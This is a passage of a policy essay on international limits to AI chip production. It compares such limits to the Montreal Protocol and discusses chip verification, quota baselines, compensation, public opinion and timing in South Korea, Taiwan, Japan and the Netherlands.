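Verifiable hardware is the closest thing the industry has to DuPont's substitutes. To check where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how chips are used in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors could then repeat part of the run to see whether it matched what the developer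 had declared.

If a treaty required such chips, owners might have to replace the ones they already had. The earlier estimate was that a freeze on installed computing power would cut yearly sales from 180% of the stock to 20%, a fall of 89%. Replacing the whole stock over four years would add sales equal to 25% of the stock each year, so sales would fall by 75% instead, but only for those four years. If a software update could make existing chips comply, there would be no replacement sales.

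Buyers may not trust the chips either. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip sold there, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A treaty would need a chip design that both Chinese and American inspectors could examine.

### Reasons to want less dependence

The producers already have reasons to worry about relying on AI demand. South Korean shares fell so quickly in November 2026 that the exchange halted trading, and the Bank of Korea has modelled a slump in which memory prices are about half the expected level. Agreeing to expand more slowly could reduce the producers' risk of building too many factories, but each company would prefer its competitors to slow down instead.

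Economists at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank urged Taiwan to use the AI boom to diversify its economy and reduce market risks, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification* (2026). On 13 October, the day of that report, Taiwan's main share index fell by 960 points after heavy losses in American technology shares.

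South Korea's government has a similar aim. When it announced November's record exports, the trade ministry listed unstable chip prices among the challenges for exporters. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, promised to develop new sources of growth beyond semiconductors and narrow the gap between large and small companies, The Korea Times reported.

Diversifying an economy during a boom is hard. In November, South Korea exported $63 billion of chips and $58.7 billion of everything else. To bring chips down to 40% of the total without selling fewer of them, other exports would have to rise 61%, to $94.5 billion. Those exports grew by about 35% in the past year. At that rate, they would take about 19 months to reach the target, even if chip exports stopped growing. But more than a third of their growth came from computer exports, mainly drives for AI data centers, and higher oil prices also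 contributed.

Neither the economists nor the minister asked for fewer chip sales. Diversification would make a future limit less costly for South Korea or Taiwan, which might make their governments more willing to accept one. But it could do little to help if the new industries, such as robots or data centers, also depended on AI.

### Public opinion in the four countries

Voters could also push governments toward limits, but public concern looks fairly weak in the two Asian producers with good polling. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), which summarises an Ipsos survey, reports that 47% of people in Japan were excited about AI products and 31%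 were anxious. Stanford HAI reported that 52% of people across the countries in the previous year's survey said AI products made them nervous.

Two-thirds of South Korea's adult internet users felt that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). Apparently many people can expect AI to threaten their jobs and still be fairly positive about it. Those fears might lead to demands for retraining or rules on workplace AI long before support for a compute cap.

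The Netherlands may be more receptive. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found people in Europe more nervous than people in Asia, although that is a regional average, not a Dutch result. The largest gap in the polling is Taiwan, which Pew didn't include. These polls are a weak guide to compute policy, since people who are nervous about AI products may have no opinion about how many chips the world should make.

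### How payments and quotas can backfire

If companies expect compensation based on their size, they have a reason to expand before the deal. Something similar happened under a carbon-credit scheme that paid factories to destroy powerful greenhouse gases. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian plants that could earn more from credits than it cost to destroy the gas. At one plant, waste of one gas rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once credits were available, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

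The usual way to stop producers from raising output to earn larger payments or quotas is to base these on a date that has already passed. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra, 1989) reports that US production of the two main CFCs rose by 11.0% and 14.3% in 1987. The extra production didn't earn companies larger quotas because the Montreal limits used 1986 as their baseline.

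An old baseline would be much harsher for AI. The world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a cap at the previous year's level would require owners to switch off about 62% of the current stock. Negotiators could avoid this by setting the total at today's level and using older figures only to divide it among companies.

Even that division could entrench the current leaders. The United States gave its CFC permits to five domestic producers and several importers in proportion to their 1986 production, according to staff at the Federal Trade Commission. HBM quotas would depend heavily on the date chosen, because SK hynix led Samsung in the second quarter of 2026 but Samsung may have been ahead by the third. Rapidus, a heavily state-backed Japanese chipmaker that planned to start mass production in 2027, would get almost nothing under any quota based on past sales, so Japan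 might oppose quotas that suited South Korea and Taiwan.

Producers also have reason to doubt long-term promises. After DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol, American lawmakers taxed CFCs and restricted some of the company's substitutes, eventually banning the most widely used one. Electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that didn't need DuPont's products. A promise to compensate chipmakers would be especially likely to be broken if it came due in a slump, when governments would also be short of money.

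Collecting the money in advance would make the promise more believable. If South Korea set aside 5% of the corporate tax it expects in 2027, it would have about $8 billion, more than donors have pledged to the ozone fund since 1991. That wouldn't compensate Samsung for a strict cap, but it could help workers and smaller suppliers, and it would still be useful if no limit ever came.

### A deal in a boom or after a slump

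Producers might find a limit easier to accept after demand fell, because they would be giving up less. DuPont changed its position on CFCs when they were earning little and the industry had spare factories. Memory makers also cut production voluntarily in bad years, as Samsung did in April 2023 after its quarterly profit fell by 96%. A government ceiling at that point would have required roughly what Samsung was already doing, and might have helped it by making competitors do the same.

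But governments often fight hardest for chip sales in a slump. South Korean banks, several of them under state control, rescued the memory maker Hynix from near collapse in 2001 and 2002. The United States treated the rescue as an unfair subsidy and imposed a duty of about 44% on Hynix's memory. A government that had just saved a chipmaker would hardly want to stop it from selling to its few remaining customers. DuPont, by contrast, could look forward to a more profitable product.

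A boom also makes the losses from a limit easier to offset. High tax revenue can fund compensation, companies can afford to retrain workers, and other customers are waiting to buy the chips that a limit keeps from one buyer. But high profits also make producers less willing to give up growth.

Negotiators could try to combine the two by agreeing during a boom on a ceiling that would take effect only after sales fell. If yearly accelerator sales dropped from 10 million to 6 million, for example, they could not rise above 6 million again. Producers would give up nothing at first and would not have to negotiate during the crisis. But they would have a strong reason to keep sales up artificially to avoid the ceiling, and their governments might help them.
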